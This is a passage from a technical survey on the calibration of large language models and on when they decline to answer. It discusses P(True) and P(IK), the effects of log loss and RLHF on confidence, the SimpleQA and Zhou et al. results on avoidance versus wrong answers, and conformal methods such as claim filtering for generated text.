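Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran a more controlled test of size in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*. They used Pythia, a family of eight models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. When predicting the next token of ordinary text, every model had an ECE below 0.1, with only small differences between sizes. When completing names in factual passages, larger models were clearly more accurate and better calibrated. On MMLU, all the models did only slightly better than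 guessing, yet ECE fell steadily with size because the larger models were less confident. Three of four other model families showed the same steady improvement, and the fourth, Meta's first LLaMA models, showed it with exceptions.

ECE can also fall when confidence doesn't change. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) examined models that state their confidence in words. Median confidence stayed between 80% and 100% at every size, and larger models were no more cautious than smaller ones. Calibration improved only because accuracy rose towards that level, so a falling ECE doesn't by itself show that a model has become better at recognizing its errors.

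### P(True): judging an answer already given

Users usually want a model to produce an answer, not choose one from a list. Kadavath and colleagues therefore had the model answer open questions, sampling each token from its predicted probabilities. They then showed it each question with its answer and asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model gives to (A). This method turns an open question into one with a one-letter answer, the format in which calibration had been good.

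The tests of P(True) covered trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics, filling in missing words in stories, and writing short programs. P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50% when the prompt had no solved examples, but reasonably calibrated when it had 20. The examples improved AUROC much less, so they mainly corrected the scale of the confidences and changed their ranking little.

Showing the model several of its own answers before asking it to judge one of them also helped. For example, if five answers to "Who was the third US president?" include Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe once, the comparison provides evidence against Monroe. This considerably improved judgments of short answers, but helped less with programs and worked solutions.

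P(True) improved with size on nearly every task. Answers with P(True) above 50% were well above the model's overall accuracy, and the difference grew with size. The researchers took this as a sign that models' ability to check answers was improving faster than their ability to produce them. But a fixed 50% threshold keeps a different share of each model's answers, so the comparison can't show whether models got better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones.

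In another experiment, models judged answers from models of other sizes. Larger models were better judges, but judges of every size found smaller models' answers easier to judge. A larger model is therefore better at spotting errors, but its own errors are harder to spot, presumably because they are more plausible.

### P(IK): predicting success before answering

P(IK), the probability that "I know", is an estimate the model makes from the question alone. Unlike P(True), it needs training. Kadavath and colleagues drew 30 answers to each trivia question and graded them. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the question went into the training data 20 times labeled "I know" and 10 times labeled "I don't know". They added an output to the model and trained it to predict the label. The ideal estimate for this question is 20/30, or about 67%.

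On new trivia questions, the largest model's P(IK) was very well calibrated, while the smallest models had larger calibration errors. The researchers then tested P(IK) on other kinds of task. The table gives AUROC values for the 52-billion-parameter model, first after training on trivia alone and then after training on the first four tasks listed.

| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
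|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Missing words in stories | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The ranking partly carried over to other tasks. Training on trivia gave an estimate that was better than chance on every task and generally carried over better in larger models, but it came close to the quality of training directly on the task only for arithmetic. Neither set of training tasks included school mathematics, where training on a wider range of tasks raised the AUROC from 0.624 to 0.752.

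Calibration transferred less well to unfamiliar tasks. P(IK), the model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, was mostly too low on them, and on missing-word prediction it was low for every question. The Brier score on that task, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 that a constant answer of 50% would score. Training on four tasks fixed the missing-word problem but made the model overconfident on school mathematics, where it had been underconfident. A threshold set on one subject would therefore produce far too many or too few refusals on another.

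P(IK) responded sensibly to new information. The model gave a P(IK) of 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. Adding a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt raised this to 78%, although the training had included no such articles. On mathematics problems, correct hints raised P(IK) more than wrong hints did, though the wrong hints still partly misled the model.

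A high P(IK) might mean only that a question is easy for everyone. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models with different pretraining data, on trivia questions that only one of them got right. Each model's average P(IK) was higher on the questions only it got right than on those only the other got right, at 46% versus 41% for the first model and 48% versus 41% for the second. So P(IK) depended slightly on what the particular model knew.

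*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) found even less evidence of self-knowledge in a later test on MMLU. Llama 3 70B, trained to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly, predicted correctly 77.6% of the time. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, trained the same way to predict whether Llama would answer correctly, reached 78.2%. If Llama had private access to its own knowledge, it should have done better than Qwen. These estimates seem to reflect mostly how hard a question is for models in general.

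### Why pretraining favours calibration

Nobody had trained the original models to be calibrated. Their calibration probably came from log loss, the quantity that pretraining minimises. If a model gives probability *q* to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is −ln *q*. Log loss is a proper scoring rule. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) explains that under such a rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities.

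Suppose a certain phrase continues with "Paris" in 80% of texts and with "Lyon" in the other 20%. A model that gives "Paris" probability *q* has an expected loss of

−0.8 ln *q* − 0.2 ln(1 − *q*).

| Probability given to "Paris" | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.592 |
| 80% | 0.500 |
| 95% | 0.640 |
| 99% | 0.929 |

The slope of this expression is −0.8/*q* + 0.2/(1 − *q*), which is zero only at *q* = 0.8. Underconfident and overconfident predictions both score worse than the true probability. A score that counted only correct first guesses would be the same for all four rows, since "Paris" has the highest probability in each.

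The loss of 0.500 is unavoidable because the text varies. Any loss above that is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) uses this fact to explain why pretraining promotes calibration. Lowering log loss means moving the model's probabilities closer to the frequencies in the data.

No real model reaches the minimum, however, and *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that even the model with the lowest proper loss in a limited family can be miscalibrated. It also proves that a model above the minimum is still close to calibrated if no simple adjustment of its probabilities would noticeably lower its loss. For example, if a model assigns 70% probability to answers that are right 60% of the time, changing 70% to 60% would cut its average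 loss on those answers from 0.696 to 0.673. A large network can easily learn such a correction, so a well-trained one should already have made it.

The loss has to be low on new data, and language models differ from older image networks in this respect. Those networks kept training after they had fitted their small datasets, when their training loss was a poor guide to their loss on new images. Language models train on so much text, often only once, that the two losses are nearly the same. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, add that developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop before it rises, while developers of image classifiers watch the error rate and often keep training past that point.

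This explains the reversal better than size does. It also fits Jiang and colleagues' suggestion about data, though Minderer and colleagues found that pretraining an image network on 300 million pictures instead of 1.3 million had no consistent effect on its calibration, so a large pretraining dataset isn't sufficient.

Next-token probabilities have remained well calibrated. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) recalibrated 45 pretrained models and lowered their log loss by less than 0.34%, so the original probabilities needed almost no correction.

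### Why calibrated words are not a policy of declining

A calibrated model can still be very inaccurate. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give the example of a model that ignores context and always predicts each word at its overall frequency in the language. Such a model is perfectly calibrated but useless for answering questions.

The model also assigns probabilities to specific wordings, while users care about meaning. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, the model gave the correct answer a probability of 0.04 when the wording was "devoted" and 0.94 when it was "dedicated". Suppose a model asked for the capital of France gives 40% to "Paris", 30% to "It's Paris", 20% to "The capital is Paris" and 10% to "Lyon". The three Paris answers total 90%, but a rule that requires a single wording to pass 50% would decline to answer.

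Nakkiran and colleagues avoided this by drawing 50 answers to each question, grouping those with the same meaning, and using the share in the largest group as the confidence. On this measure, models with only pretraining were well calibrated when they answered directly, but post-training often destroyed that calibration. Size made no significant difference, and even models with under a billion parameters did well. Kadavath and colleagues saw gains with size on multiple-choice questions, but they used a narrower measure, the probability of a single letter. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), which tested how changes of wording affect confidence estimates, found only a mild and inconsistent improvement with size.

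A model can also give varied answers to a question it is able to answer. Kadavath and colleagues tried using the spread of a model's answers to identify which questions it could answer. On programming problems, this worked less well as models grew, because larger models wrote many different programs that were all correct.

Even word-by-word calibration breaks down in longer texts. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compared models' uncertainty while writing with their log loss on human text. The two should match, but the models' uncertainty rose as they wrote, because each slightly odd word became part of the context for the next. Larger size helped moderately on programming problems, but on encyclopedia passages and stories, uncertainty rose about as fast in models with 70 billion parameters as in models with half a billion.

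Even a perfect probability for every meaning would not determine whether a model should answer. Chow's rule also needs the penalties for an error and for declining, and log loss includes neither. Log loss rewards a model for predicting what a writer would put next, and in a quiz book nearly every question comes with an answer. Suppose a model can't tell which of 20 towns is right. Its best prediction gives each town about 5% and "I don't know" the tiny probability it has in quiz books. These probabilities are calibrated, yet when the model writes, it will almost always name a town, and about 95% of the time the town will be wrong. Pretraining makes "I don't know" likely where people tend to write it, which depends on what the writers knew rather than on what the model has learned.

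## Instruction-tuned models began to answer where they used to avoid, 2023 to 2024

Most of the encouraging results of 2020 to 2022 came from models with no post-training. The chatbots released to the public from late 2022 had all been post-trained, and in 2023 and 2024 researchers found that post-training changed both how confident models were and how often they declined to answer. The scores in this section all come from models that developers have since replaced.

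### Calibration before and after post-training

OpenAI published the best-known comparison of calibration before and after post-training in March 2023, when it introduced GPT-4. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, it measured how closely the probability the model gave each lettered option matched how often that option was right. The expected calibration error (ECE) rose about tenfold, from 0.007 after pretraining to 0.074 after post-training. Both figures come from the same model, so size can't explain the difference.

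Preference training is one likely cause. In its common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a second program learns to predict which they will prefer. This program gives each response a score, called the reward. The language model then learns to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving far from its earlier probabilities. The ideal result is

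new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β),

where a larger β means a stronger penalty for moving.

Suppose that on a group of two-option questions, a model gives its favoured option a probability of 60% and is right 60% of the time. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The model can't distinguish the questions it gets wrong from those it gets right, so its favoured option earns 0.6 on average and the other earns 0.4. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds on the favoured option by exp(0.2/0.1), or 7.4. The model's confidence rises from 60% to 92%, but its accuracy stays at 60%. This change increases the average reward even though it worsens log loss.

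In this simple case the ranking stays the same. A question that started at 70% ends at 99%, still above the one that went from 60% to 92%. Real rewards also depend on tone, length and apparent helpfulness, which could change the order. OpenAI's ECE figures don't show whether the order changed in GPT-4.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three stages of one 7-billion-parameter model. The pretrained version (Mistral 7B) and a version trained further on example responses were fairly well calibrated. A third version, which was also trained on preferred and rejected responses using direct preference optimization, was badly miscalibrated. Training in the first two stages uses a proper scoring rule and training in the third doesn't, which fits the explanation above, though this is only one line of models.

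The chat format may add to the problem. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer supplied by the user. A model asked to check its previous answer is therefore biased towards accepting it.

A post-trained model can still be better calibrated than its predecessor. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its answer a probability of about 96%, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at similar probabilities. The researchers suggested that calibration may improve with scale, but OpenAI hadn't disclosed GPT-4's size, and the two models also differed in training.

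### Correct, avoidant or incorrect

Calibration figures don't show how often a model declines. The largest study of that question in this period came from Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, which appeared in *Nature*. They tested 32 models from three families:

- Ten GPT models from OpenAI, from a GPT-3 version with 350 million parameters to two versions of GPT-4.
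- Ten LLaMA models from Meta, with 7 to 70 billion parameters.
- Twelve models from BLOOM, an open research project, with 560 million to 176 billion parameters.

Some models were "raw", meaning they had only been pretrained, while the "shaped up" models had also gone through instruction tuning, training on human feedback or similar steps.

The questions covered five kinds of task. To put them on one difficulty scale, the researchers asked people how likely an average person was to answer incorrectly, then matched those estimates to measurable features of each question.

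| Task | Questions | Basis of the difficulty score | Example, with expected human failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3,142 | Number of carries | 24427 + 7120 (35%) |
| Anagrams | 1,570 | Number of letters | "ngiotuq", for "quoting" (50%) |
| Geography | 2,341 | How little known the city is | The largest city within 27 km of Toronto (92%) |
| Science | 1,544 | Human ratings | What light shining through a diamond can do (37%) |
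| Transforming text | 730 | Length, and how much the text must change | Shortening the keynotes in a conference agenda (55%) |

The models received each question in 15 wordings and produced about 4.2 million responses. Hand-written rules sorted these into correct, incorrect and avoidant. A response counted as avoidant if it didn't answer the question, whether the model explained why it couldn't, objected on ethical grounds or wrote something irrelevant.

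Both correct and incorrect answers became more common as models grew and received more post-training. In the GPT family, avoidance fell drastically between the smallest GPT-3 model and text-davinci-003, a tuned version of the largest, and wrong answers increasingly replaced it. Avoidance rose slightly in GPT-3.5-turbo and almost disappeared in GPT-4. The LLaMA models changed in the same direction, but less.

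Models made more errors on questions that people expected to be hard, but in most cases they didn't avoid those questions more. The last three GPT models showed a weak tendency to do so on anagrams, geography and science, as did a few LLaMA models on anagrams and science. Even on the easiest questions, no LLaMA model reached 60% correct, after adjusting for lucky guesses in science. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty.

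### Separating size from tuning

The GPT results combine the effects of several changes. The four raw GPT-3 models differ in size but were trained on the same amount of text. The three text-davinci models all have 175 billion parameters, so differences among them must come from something other than size. GPT-4 may differ from the earlier models in size, amount of training text and other respects.

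BLOOM and LLaMA allow a cleaner comparison because nine of their tuned models have a raw counterpart with the same size and pretraining. Zhou and colleagues plotted these pairs and other models whose training compute they knew, with separate trends for raw and tuned models. At similar training compute, tuned models avoided answering far less often and gave far more wrong answers.

Larger models avoided fewer questions even without tuning. Among raw models, the share of correct answers rose with computation and the share of wrong answers rose considerably, which left a smaller share of avoided questions. Among tuned models, extra computation brought more correct answers, but the share of wrong answers did not fall.

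The researchers also calculated wrong answers as a share of all responses that weren't correct:

incorrect / (incorrect + avoidant).

This share rose strongly with scale. The tendency has been called ultracrepidarianism, an old word for giving opinions on matters beyond one's knowledge. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis later called the same share the "hallucination rate".

The separation is only partial. BLOOM was tuned on many tasks, while LLaMA was tuned with human feedback and safety training, so the comparison doesn't identify which kind of training reduced avoidance. Only three of the nine pairs are LLaMA models. The trend with computation combines model families that also differ in training data.

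### Was the early avoidance worth anything?

A raw model continues text, so it may follow a question with something that isn't an answer. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that much of the raw models' avoidance was of this kind. Such a response doesn't show that the model detected that it couldn't answer, so the fall in avoidance doesn't show that larger or tuned models lost an ability to detect this. Some tuned models gave more responses explaining that they couldn't answer, which Zhou and colleagues count as progress, but the pattern was inconsistent and too weak to offset the overall fall.

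The change still mattered for users, because irrelevant text is easier to dismiss than a plausible wrong answer. In a second study, the researchers asked people to judge whether responses were correct. SiliconANGLE's *Study* (2024) reports that people accepted wrong answers about 10% of the time on easy questions and 40% on hard ones. Most participants weren't experts, so specialists might catch more errors in their own fields.

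The tuned models mostly didn't decline more often as questions got harder and their errors became more common, as they should have if they could usefully predict their own errors. This weak link between avoidance and difficulty is better evidence about abstention because it doesn't depend on how one interprets the raw models' output.

However, some of the prompts discouraged declining to answer. One text task told the model to produce nothing except the requested output, and a science prompt told it to choose the correct option from a list. A model trained to follow instructions would be disobeying them if it wrote "I'm not sure". The study therefore measured how models responded to ordinary prompts like those most people use, and didn't test whether they could decline if invited to.

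Another objection was the paper's age. Haya Coll, a computational linguist at the Autonomous University of Madrid, pointed out that *Nature* received it in June 2023 and published it more than a year later. He thought the conclusions might well extend to GPT-4o and Llama 3, which were built in a similar way, but not to OpenAI's o1 models, which work through a problem at length before answering. When he tried some of the paper's example prompts on o1-preview, it did much better than GPT-4 had.

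Zhou and colleagues answered such doubts with examples from o1-mini, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. On tasks from the hardest 1% of their collection, all four gave wrong answers instead of declining. The o1 models often spent 50 to more than 140 seconds before answering. Errors on easy tasks also persisted. For example, o1-preview unscrambled "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the problem, so they show that it persisted but not how common it was. Haya Coll's trial had a different limitation, since getting more questions right doesn't show that a model declines the ones it would get wrong.

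The researchers attribute the pattern to developers' goals. Benchmarks rewarded correct answers, and post-training usually penalised hedging. In *How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?*, team member Moros-Daval (2025) proposed selective answering as a remedy, for example with a confidence threshold of 80%. She also proposed accounting for how hard people find each question, so that users could learn where they can safely rely on a model.

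### SimpleQA

In late 2024 OpenAI released SimpleQA, a test that directly records when a model declines to answer (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). It has 4,326 short factual questions, including the one about *To Serve and Protect* from the first section (the station was KVOS-TV). Each has a single answer that shouldn't change over time. One person wrote the question and answer, a second answered independently, and the researchers kept the question only if the two answers matched.

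A ChatGPT-based grader marks each response correct, incorrect or not attempted. "I don't know" and advice to look the answer up both count as not attempted. A wrong answer is marked incorrect even if the model hedges, for example by naming the wrong footballer and adding that it isn't sure. The researchers read 300 graded responses and disagreed with two of the grades.

Their results are below, with wrong answers as a share of non-correct responses calculated from the other columns.

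| Model | Correct | Not attempted | Incorrect | Wrong share of non-correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 75.3% | 19.6% | 21% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 75.0% | 19.3% | 20% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5% | 39.6% | 36.9% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 35.0% | 36.1% | 51% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6% | 0.9% | 90.5% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 1.0% | 60.8% | 98% |
| o1-mini | 8.1% | 28.5% | 63.4% | 69% |
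| o1-preview | 42.7% | 9.2% | 48.1% | 84% |

Claude 3 Opus, the largest Claude 3 model, attempted 35 percentage points more of the questions than Claude 3 Sonnet. Its shares of correct and wrong answers were both 18 points higher, so the two models would score about the same if each wrong answer cancelled out a correct one.

A model that makes fewer errors can still have a higher ratio in the last column. The larger model, o1-preview, gave fewer wrong answers than o1-mini because it correctly answered many questions that o1-mini had missed or declined. Its ratio was higher because it rarely declined the questions it couldn't answer correctly, and was less likely to do so than o1-mini.

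All eight models had gone through post-training, but Claude 3 Haiku declined three-quarters of the questions and GPT-4o mini declined fewer than one in a hundred. Post-training therefore doesn't always stop models from declining. The difference between developers is larger than any difference between model sizes in the table, which suggests that the developers' training choices mattered a great deal.

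Wei and colleagues combined the results into an F-score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. They acknowledged that this score can reward guessing. Answering one more question raises the expected score whenever the answer's chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. GPT-4o scored 38.4%, so any guess with more than about a 19% chance of being right would raise its expected score.

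In addition to an F-score, the SimpleQA paper suggested a score that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −*p* for an error. At *p* = 9, a model must get more than 90% of its attempts right to score above zero, and none of the eight models tested did. All eight scored below zero even at *p* = 1, so a program that declined every question would beat them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a lower F-score than GPT-4o but did better at *p* = 1 (−7 against −23). A later section covers research that used SimpleQA to test whether models adjust when told the penalty in advance.

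### Stated confidence and repeated answers

Wei and colleagues also asked four of the OpenAI models for a best guess and a percentage confidence. Answers given with higher confidence were more often correct, and the larger models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, were better calibrated than their smaller counterparts, GPT-4o mini and o1-mini. But all four consistently overstated their confidence.

In a second test, they asked each question 100 times and compared how often the most common answer appeared with how often it was right. The larger model in each pair again did better, and for o1-preview the two figures roughly matched. The frequency of its answers was therefore better calibrated than the percentage it stated, but a user who asks only once can't see that frequency.

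These results concern calibration and don't show that the larger models ranked their answers better. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini both attempted 99% of the questions, so GPT-4o's better calibration didn't lead it to decline more often.

The choice of questions probably exaggerates the overconfidence. Question writers saw responses from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question only if at least one response was wrong. Even a perfectly calibrated model would tend to look overconfident on questions selected because it, or a similar model, answered them incorrectly. The Claude models also scored low, which suggests the questions were hard in general, but the confidence tests included only OpenAI models.

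Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions had problems, such as ambiguous wording or more than one right answer. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) also found incorrect labels, near-duplicate questions and an uneven spread of topics, and built a cleaned set of 1,000 questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best F-score on it at the time, 55.6.

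## Carrying rejection and conformal guarantees over to generated text

Image classifiers choose from a fixed list of labels, and SimpleQA asks for one short fact at a time. People mostly ask language models for longer, more open-ended text, so the older rejection and conformal methods need new confidence scores and new kinds of guarantee.

### What changes when the output is text

A classifier can compare the probabilities of all its labels, but a language model can't do this for every text it could write, because the number of possible texts is unlimited. Different wordings also split the probability of one answer, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" did in an earlier example. Some questions have several right answers. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) gives the prompt "Tell me a European capital", for which London and Paris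 are equally good answers.

Longer answers can be partly right. If a biography contains nineteen true statements and one false one, a system that can only release or withhold the whole text must either release the error or discard the nineteen true statements. A model's chance of success can also change as it writes. For example, it may start a mathematics problem well, make a mistake in the fourth step and base the remaining steps on it.

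Generated text is also harder to mark. Researchers often count a response as right if its similarity to a reference answer, measured by a score such as ROUGE, which compares wording, passes a cutoff. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, applied several confidence measures to GPT-3.5's answers to trivia questions. The probability of the response had the lowest AUROC of these measures when the cutoff was below 0.2 and the highest when it was above 0.8. They found no principled way to choose the cutoff, so how confidence measures compare can depend on an arbitrary choice.

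### Confidence scores for free text

The simplest score is sequence probability. A model writes one token at a time, and the probability of the whole text is the product of the tokens' probabilities. Long texts therefore score low whatever their quality. If every token has a probability of 90%, a 3-token answer scores 73% and a 30-token answer scores 4%.

Length normalisation averages the logarithms of the token probabilities, which puts both answers back at 90%. But the average can stay high even when the one token that matters has a low probability. In "The bridge opened in 1932", a model may give every word except the year a probability near 1. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues found that the unnormalised version always did at least as well as the normalised one in their experiments.

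Another approach is to ask the same question several times, since a model's answers should vary less when it has learned the fact than when it is guessing. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues take the model's default answer, randomly sample ten more, and ask the model how many of the ten mean the same as the default. They call this number the match count. A finer version, the expected match count, averages the possible counts, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If the model gives 60% to "7" and 40% to "8", the expected match count is 7.4.

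Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures how widely a model's repeated answers to a question spread over different meanings. Suppose a model answers "When did the bridge open?" five times, with "1932", "In 1932", "It opened in 1932", "1935" and "In 1935". These five answers have only two meanings, since three give the year as 1932 and two give it as 1935.

1. Group the answers by meaning, usually with the help of another language model. Here there are two groups, one of three answers and one of two.
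2. Estimate the probability of each meaning from its share of the samples, 0.6 and 0.4.
3. Compute the entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, which is −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.67.

The score would be 0 if all five answers had the same meaning, and ln 5, or 1.61, if all five had different meanings. Without grouping by meaning, these five wordings would also have scored 1.61, although they give only two different years.

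Semantic entropy is calculated for a question, not for a particular answer. It is 0.67 whether the system releases "1932" or "1935", though the samples support 1932 more strongly. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues therefore doubt that it can be used directly to decide whether to release a given response. Neither measure helps when a model repeats the same mistake, because five samples of "1935" have an entropy of 0.

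A probe reads the model's internal activations instead of its output. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used a two-layer network with about ten thousand parameters. They had a language model write many complete solutions to mathematics problems, marked each final answer right or wrong, and labelled every position in the solution with that result. A 300-token solution with a wrong answer thus gives 300 examples labelled "wrong". They trained the probe with log loss, so its ideal output at each position is the probability that a solution with this beginning will end in the right answer. Training requires only one solution per question, but it also requires access to the model's activations and a supply of problems with checkable answers.

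### Stopping midway through reasoning

The probe estimates the chance of success at every token, so a system can abandon a solution before the model finishes it. Davidov and colleagues assign a reward of 1 to a right answer, 0 to a wrong answer, and a fixed value *r* between the two for stopping. The system stops as soon as the estimate falls below *r*. This is Chow's rule with *r* = 1 − *d*, applied after every token. With *r* = 0.3, the estimate might start at 60%, rise to 75% after a good first step, and fall to 20% after an arithmetic slip, when the system would stop.

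Davidov and colleagues prove that with perfect estimates this rule earns at least as much on average as deciding from the question alone or never stopping. It doesn't always beat a single check at a later point, because models sometimes correct their mistakes in a solution that looked hopeless.

They tested the method on two small models, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the models were right 87% and 88% of the time when they answered everything. When the system declined 10% of the problems, accuracy on the rest was 92%, and when it declined 90%, accuracy was 99%. The gain from declining 10% was modest, since the model would have solved roughly half of the declined problems.

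The gains were larger on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. The table gives each method's accuracy on the problems it answered after declining the other 90%. The middle columns show the best competing method of each kind.

| Model | No abstention | Decision from the question alone | One check after 100 tokens | Check at every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 34% | 33% | 64% |
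| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 69% | 75% | 91% |

Phi-3-mini can solve 16 of every 100 problems, so if it answered only ten of them, a perfect ranking would have produced no errors. The ten chosen by the probe included three or four wrong answers, compared with six or seven for the other methods. Asking the models whether they could solve a problem, or training them to say whether they could, gave results close to those without abstention.

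Waiting for evidence uses some computation. At 10% abstention, the method saved 63% to 86% as many tokens as deciding from the question alone would have, and at 90% it saved 92% to 95% as many. A probe trained on school problems did nearly as well on competition problems as a probe trained on competition problems, so it seems to have learned a fairly general sign of a failing solution.

Davidov and colleagues set the threshold to decline a chosen share of problems, so only the probe's ranking mattered, not its calibration.

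### Split conformal prediction

None of these scores limits how often a system will be wrong. Conformal prediction adds a limit by checking the score on questions with known answers. Its most common form, split conformal prediction, works like this for a multiple-choice test:

1. Set aside a calibration set of *n* questions with known answers, none of which the model has trained on.
2. Choose a nonconformity score, which is high when an answer fits the question badly. A simple one is 1 minus the probability the model gives to that answer.
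3. Compute the score of the correct answer to each calibration question, and sort the scores.
4. Choose α, the failure rate to tolerate. The threshold is the *k*th smallest score, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
5. For a new question, return every answer with a score at or below the threshold.

Suppose nine calibration questions have scores of 0.04, 0.07, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.85, and we accept a failure rate of 20%. Then *k* is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the threshold is the eighth score, 0.60, so the system returns every option with a probability of at least 40%. If the model gives four options 50%, 42%, 5% and 3%, the system returns the first two. If it gives one option 93%, the system returns only that one, and if it gives all four about 25%, the system returns nothing.

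The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the nine calibration questions and the new one is equally likely. Independent draws from one source satisfy this condition. Under exchangeability, the score of the new question's correct answer is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the sorted list. In eight of those places it is no higher than the threshold, so the returned set contains the correct answer with probability 80%.

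In general this probability is at least 1 − α. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) also gives an upper bound of 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1), so the method is only slightly more cautious than necessary. A stricter target requires more calibration data. With nine questions and a tolerance of 5%, *k* would be 10, and because there is no tenth score, the system has to return every option. A 95% guarantee requires at least 19 calibration questions to avoid this.

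The 80% is an average over possible calibration sets and new questions, so a particular calibration set may give more or less. Geifman and El-Yaniv's threshold for classifiers has a stronger guarantee, which holds for the calibration set actually used with probability at least 1 − δ, for a small δ.

### Returning several answers

A system can't score every possible text, so *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) builds a set of candidate answers by sampling. The system draws one answer at a time and discards it if its probability is too low or if it closely resembles one already in the set. It stops when a confidence score for the whole set is high enough, or after 20 draws. All three thresholds are chosen using calibration data. With probability at least 1 − δ over that data, the method guarantees that at least a share 1 − ε of new prompts from the same source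 will get a set containing an acceptable answer.

The number of draws needed depends on how often the model gives an acceptable answer. Suppose draws are independent and the user wants an acceptable answer for 90% of prompts. A model with a 50% chance per draw needs 4 draws, and one with a 20% chance needs 11. A model with a 10% chance still fails on 12% of prompts after 20 draws. If 20 is the limit, the method finds no valid thresholds and abstains on the whole task.

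Quach and colleagues tested this on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions, and the average failure rate never exceeded the target. On trivia, a stopping rule that used the answers' probabilities gave sets less than half as large as those from a rule that only counted samples. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) has a similar aim but lets the threshold depend on the prompt.

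This approach withholds nothing from the user, who must then find the acceptable answer in the set. Choosing among three draft reports is feasible for a radiologist but probably not for a patient.

### Removing doubtful claims

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, return a single answer and make it less specific. They have GPT-4 split its response into separate claims, score each claim, delete those below a cutoff, and join the rest into a new text. Their best scoring method counted how many times a claim reappeared in five further responses to the same prompt.

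For each calibration response, the method finds the lowest cutoff that would have removed every false claim. Suppose a biography has four claims with scores of 5, 4, 2 and 1, and only the claim that scored 2 is false. The cutoff must be above 2, which also removes the true claim that scored 1. The conformal quantile of these cutoffs becomes the cutoff for new responses. If the new prompts come from the same source as the calibration prompts, the shortened text has a probability of at least 1 − α of containing no false claims.

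Mohri and Hashimoto checked the claims by hand for 50 prompts in each of three tests. On biographies, where most of GPT-4's responses contained at least one false claim, they raised the share of entirely true responses to about 80% by removing around half of the claims. On questions people had typed into Google, removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share from 78% to 93%. On mathematics problems, removing a tenth raised it by about 15 percentage points.

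An empty response counts as true because it contains no false claims, so the method can always reach its target. With only 25 calibration prompts, the share of true responses varied between splits of the data with a standard deviation of about 9 points, so a target of 80% could easily give 71% in practice.

Deleting claims one at a time suits biographies better than proofs, because a step in a proof depends on earlier steps. If the filter deletes "*x* = 4" and keeps "so 2*x* = 8", the second statement is unsupported. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as true. It uses a graph of which claims depend on which others, but *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) points out that the correct graph may not be available in practice.

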